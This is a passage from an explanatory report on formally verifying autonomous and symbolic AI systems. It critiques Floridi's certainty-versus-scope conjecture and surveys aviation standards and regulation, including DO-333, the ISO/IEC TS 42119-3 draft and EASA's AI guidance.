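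These figures are a weak guide to autonomous vehicles. Of the 30 deaths from software errors, 28 came from one failed missile interception, so a single event largely determines the percentage. The data also come from a time when people made most of the decisions. A driverless shuttle has no driver to misread a display, and its software makes the driver's decisions, so faulty software decisions probably matter more. Formal methods can also find some faults in how people and machines interact. Winikoff mentions work by John Rushby and others, who used model checking to find situations where a pilot would probably be wrong about which mode the aircraft was in.

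Later verification work addresses several of the objections. Dennis and colleagues make claims only about what an agent decides given its beliefs, and they state their assumptions in each property. Their satellite program was also more than a toy example. Webster and colleagues combined model checking with simulation and experiments, much as Winikoff had recommended.

The two sides always held similar views. Winikoff also argued in the 2010 paper that testing alone is not enough, partly because tests are hard to combine. If a robot must reach a room and then clean it, separate tests of the two tasks may not cover cleaning from the position in which it arrives. Separate proofs can avoid this problem if the first guarantees what the second assumes about that position. Winikoff later worked with Fisher and others on a plan for certifying autonomous systems, which divides a system into three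 layers and considers what evidence each needs. They accept that nobody can yet turn written standards directly into formal specifications for tools to check.

### Does more scope mean less certainty?

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that the limits of verification are fundamental, and that no AI system can be both perfectly reliable and broad. The conjecture gives each system a certainty C and a scope S:

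- C = 1 − the highest probability of a wrong answer on any input
- S = K(I) + K(O)

I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the set. The conjecture is that C × S ≤ k, where k is the same constant for every "sufficiently expressive" system. Floridi does not claim to have proved this, and suspects it may be only a pattern that holds in practice.

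The inequality does not work as written. Floridi specifies in a footnote that k is less than 1. His example of a system with perfect certainty (C = 1) is a pocket calculator, so its scope would have to be less than 1 bit. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the calculator's inputs and outputs would both need descriptions of zero length. Excluding the calculator as too simple does not help, because the same limit would apply to any other system with perfect certainty.

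A larger k would not fix the conjecture, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure breadth. A very short program can describe "all texts of up to a million characters", so the inputs of a chatbot may have low complexity. A list of 1,000 random passwords has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. For any k, we can pick a random list whose shortest description is longer than k bits and build a device that accepts only the entries on the list and returns each one unchanged. The device never makes a mistake, so C = 1 even though S is greater than k. Only the phrase "sufficiently expressive" could rule it out, and Floridi does not define that phrase exactly.

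The inequality is also much stronger than Floridi's informal claim, which is only that broad systems always have some chance of error. If k is less than 1 and a system has a scope of 100 bits, C must be below 0.01, so some input would have to produce a wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

Floridi also appeals to limits in computer science, such as the theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. But an engineer needs a proof about only one program, and can write that program to make the proof easier. Anthropic's no-crash proofs cover a vast range of inputs, whereas nobody can state precisely what it means to recognise every pedestrian. The lack of a precise requirement seems to explain why certainty is so rare in open-ended tasks better than the size of the input space does.

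Floridi's practical advice doesn't depend on the inequality. He recommends putting a small verified core inside a larger system of learned components, with fallbacks between them, and reporting both how reliable a result is and how wide a range of situations it covers. He thinks regulators should ask for a measured and manageable risk instead of a promise that an autonomous car will never have an accident.

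### What standards and regulators ask for

Aviation has had rules for formal evidence since 2011, when the standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to its DO-178C standard for airborne software. DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise require tests or reviews. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must justify every assumption and show that the formal requirements match the original ones. They must still run tests on the aircraft's actual computer, since a proof about code can't show that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

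ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, an international guide to verifying AI systems, is still in preparation. ISO/IEC (2025) put a final draft to a vote from July to September 2025 and referred it back to the committee in October. A second draft reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC (2026). The US standards body ANSI lists that draft as the latest version.

The 2025 draft covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as additions to ordinary testing. It recommends writing formal specifications, building an abstract model, checking the model with tools and then monitoring the system in use. It notes that the analysis may need to be repeated after software updates or when there is new data. But it leaves the choice of methods to each organisation, and most of its detailed examples concern neural networks.

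The draft also states incorrectly that loops in a model contribute to an infinite number of states and so to state explosion. Loops allow endless runs without adding states. The shuttle's first model, for example, has endless runs but only 16 states.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which extends the guidance to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The paper is not binding, and the consultation on it closed on 12 August.

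*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains how EASA distinguishes logic- and knowledge-based AI from ordinary rule-based software. In ordinary software, people write every rule into the code, and engineers can trace each output back to a requirement. In a knowledge-based system, an engine draws inferences from a knowledge base, so EASA wants evidence that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative. Developers must also define the conditions in which the system may operate. The shuttle's five fixed rules would probably count as ordinary software, and a diagnostic engine like Livingstone probably as AI.

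According to the same summary, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, and aims for uncertainty that developers can bound and manage. That goal is sensible for large systems but too pessimistic for small ones, since a model checker can cover every state of a small rule base. A reviewer should expect exhaustive checks wherever they are feasible.

According to EASA's conference paper, an AI-based tool may not need formal approval, called qualification, if something independent fully verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A language model that writes proofs for a proof checker might therefore not need qualification.

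Binding rules for symbolic AI in aviation will take longer. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning first and that knowledge-based systems will follow. A second proposal is meant to adapt the framework to each area of aviation. Until then, developers of a symbolic system for aircraft can use the draft guidance to prepare but will have to agree with the regulator case by case on what evidence is enough.
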